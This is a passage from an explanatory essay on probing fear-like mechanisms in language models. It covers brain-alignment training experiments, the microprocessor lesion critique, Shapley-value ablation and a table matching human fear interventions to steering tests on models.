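Researchers can also directly change how closely a model matches brain activity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 stories.

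During training, an added component learned to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's activations. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of the training signal that would normally change the model to make this prediction easier, so the model changed to make it harder. The comparison models had the same training with shuffled brain images. Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs of models that were equally good at predicting words but clearly differed in how well they predicted the recordings. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, this left six of the eight participants.

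They then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the comparison models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. This result was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of brain data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the other. The misaligned models did worse in all five areas of language tested, including grammar and meaning, but none of these differences was significant when averaged across models. Models trained to match the brain more closely outperformed the comparison models in every setting, but did worse than the original models in some.

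So the information that lets a model predict brain activity overlaps with information that is useful for language. A "win" only means that one model was significantly better on a dataset, so the win rates don't show how much better it was. The tests also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, so they measured what information the models still contained rather than what the models could do with it.

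Merlin and Toneva trained the models against many language regions at once, and the match became worse across much of the brain, so the experiment doesn't test a match with one circuit. A fear version would need to remove information that predicts activity in the amygdala while preserving information that predicts activity in other regions, such as the hippocampus and the visual cortex. If the model then made fewer defensive choices but was otherwise unchanged, its match with the amygdala would be more than a side effect of understanding stories. The amygdala's weak signal would make this difficult, because the training can only remove information that the recordings reveal.

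### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean double dissociation can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a completely understood chip from early home computers. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

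Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for some games but not others. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher could have claimed to have found a *Donkey Kong* transistor or a *Space Invaders* transistor. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game needs at startup and another doesn't. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the warning to attempts to understand AI systems.

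A unit whose removal stops a model from fleeing a bear might have a general function, like the *Donkey Kong* transistors, rather than one specific to threats. For example, it might compare two numbers, and the model might need it to work out that 5 metres is closer than 500. Researchers should therefore test each ablation on many kinds of threat, including some without numbers, and on harmless tasks that need the same comparisons. Jonas and Kording similarly say that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

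The paper led some neuroscientists to question their aims as well as their methods. The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming responded with an essay, *False functional inference*, which describes "some soul searching" about what the field is trying to achieve, according to Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016).

Fakhar and Hilgetag replied that part of the problem was removing one element at a time, and they tested this on a small network that had learned to play *Space Invaders*. It played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Silencing one unit, neuron 0, hardly changed the score. Cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, so a malfunctioning part can evidently do more harm than a missing one.

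They then removed many different combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution across all the combinations. Suppose a model has two "afraid" directions, and either is enough to produce a full defensive response, with a score of 10. Removing only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Each direction's Shapley value is 5, the average of the 10 points it adds when the other is missing and the 0 it adds when the other is present. In the network they tested, neuron 0 was the most important unit by this measure.

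The number of combinations doubles with every added unit, so researchers can't test them all in a large model. They could test all 1,024 combinations of ten candidate directions. The method would still not show what a direction computes. For example, a part that compares distances could have a high Shapley value for fleeing.

### Predictions from human fear

Several findings about people could serve as predictions for a text model. The drug effects in the table are standard pharmacology.

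| Intervention in people | Effect | Counterpart in a text model | Matching result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to both amygdalas | Little fear of outside threats, intact concept of fear | Remove the "afraid" direction | No defensive choices, but good descriptions of fear |
| Stimulating the amygdala | Fear that grows with the voltage | Add the direction at increasing strengths | More and more defensive choices in safe situations |
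| Carbon dioxide, in patients without working amygdalas | Panic | None | None |
| Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam | Less anxiety, and drowsiness | Weaken many units slightly | Fewer defensive choices before other abilities suffer |
| Beta blockers, such as propranolol | A slower heart | None | None |

The prediction from amygdala damage is the hardest for current models to meet. Researchers usually derive an "afraid" direction from stories about frightened characters, so the model probably uses it to describe fear. Removing it might impair the model's descriptions of fear without changing its choices, which is the opposite of what happened to SM. A better candidate would be a direction derived from the model's own choices, by comparing its activations just before it flees with those just before it carries on.

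The stimulation test is easier to run, and steering along random directions can serve as the control, as sham stimulation does in brain studies. The closest existing evidence is Tagliabue and colleagues' negative result for fear. A verbal response would be weak evidence, because steering may only make the model more likely to write words like "I'm terrified".

Benzodiazepines strengthen an inhibitory signal throughout the brain, so they don't correspond to changing any one direction. Brain damage also differs from ablation in a network because people may live with a damaged amygdala for decades, and other regions can take over some of its work in that time. A network's connections stay fixed after an ablation unless researchers retrain it. Temporarily silencing a brain region would be a closer parallel, but most of the evidence from this method comes from animals.

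The two rows without a counterpart both concern the body. Carbon dioxide changes the chemistry of the blood, and propranolol mainly blocks the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Researchers can tell a model that it is suffocating, but the model receives this as text, just as it would a message about a bear, so they can't use it to separate an internal alarm from an external one. They also can't use a model to test how a pounding heart feeds back into fear.

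A claim about mechanism must also explain how the parts affect one another. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) offers a possible design. A model answers 30 questions about psychiatric symptoms in each of 50 rounds. When answering each question, it sees only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers alter one of 12 internal components linked to the symptoms and track how the others change. A fear study could use components for detecting danger, watching for threats and planning an escape, then check whether a change in one spreads to the others in the order seen in animals. The last 25 rounds could show whether the change outlasts the intervention. But the model carries only its written answers from one round to the next, so any lasting effect would have to pass through them.
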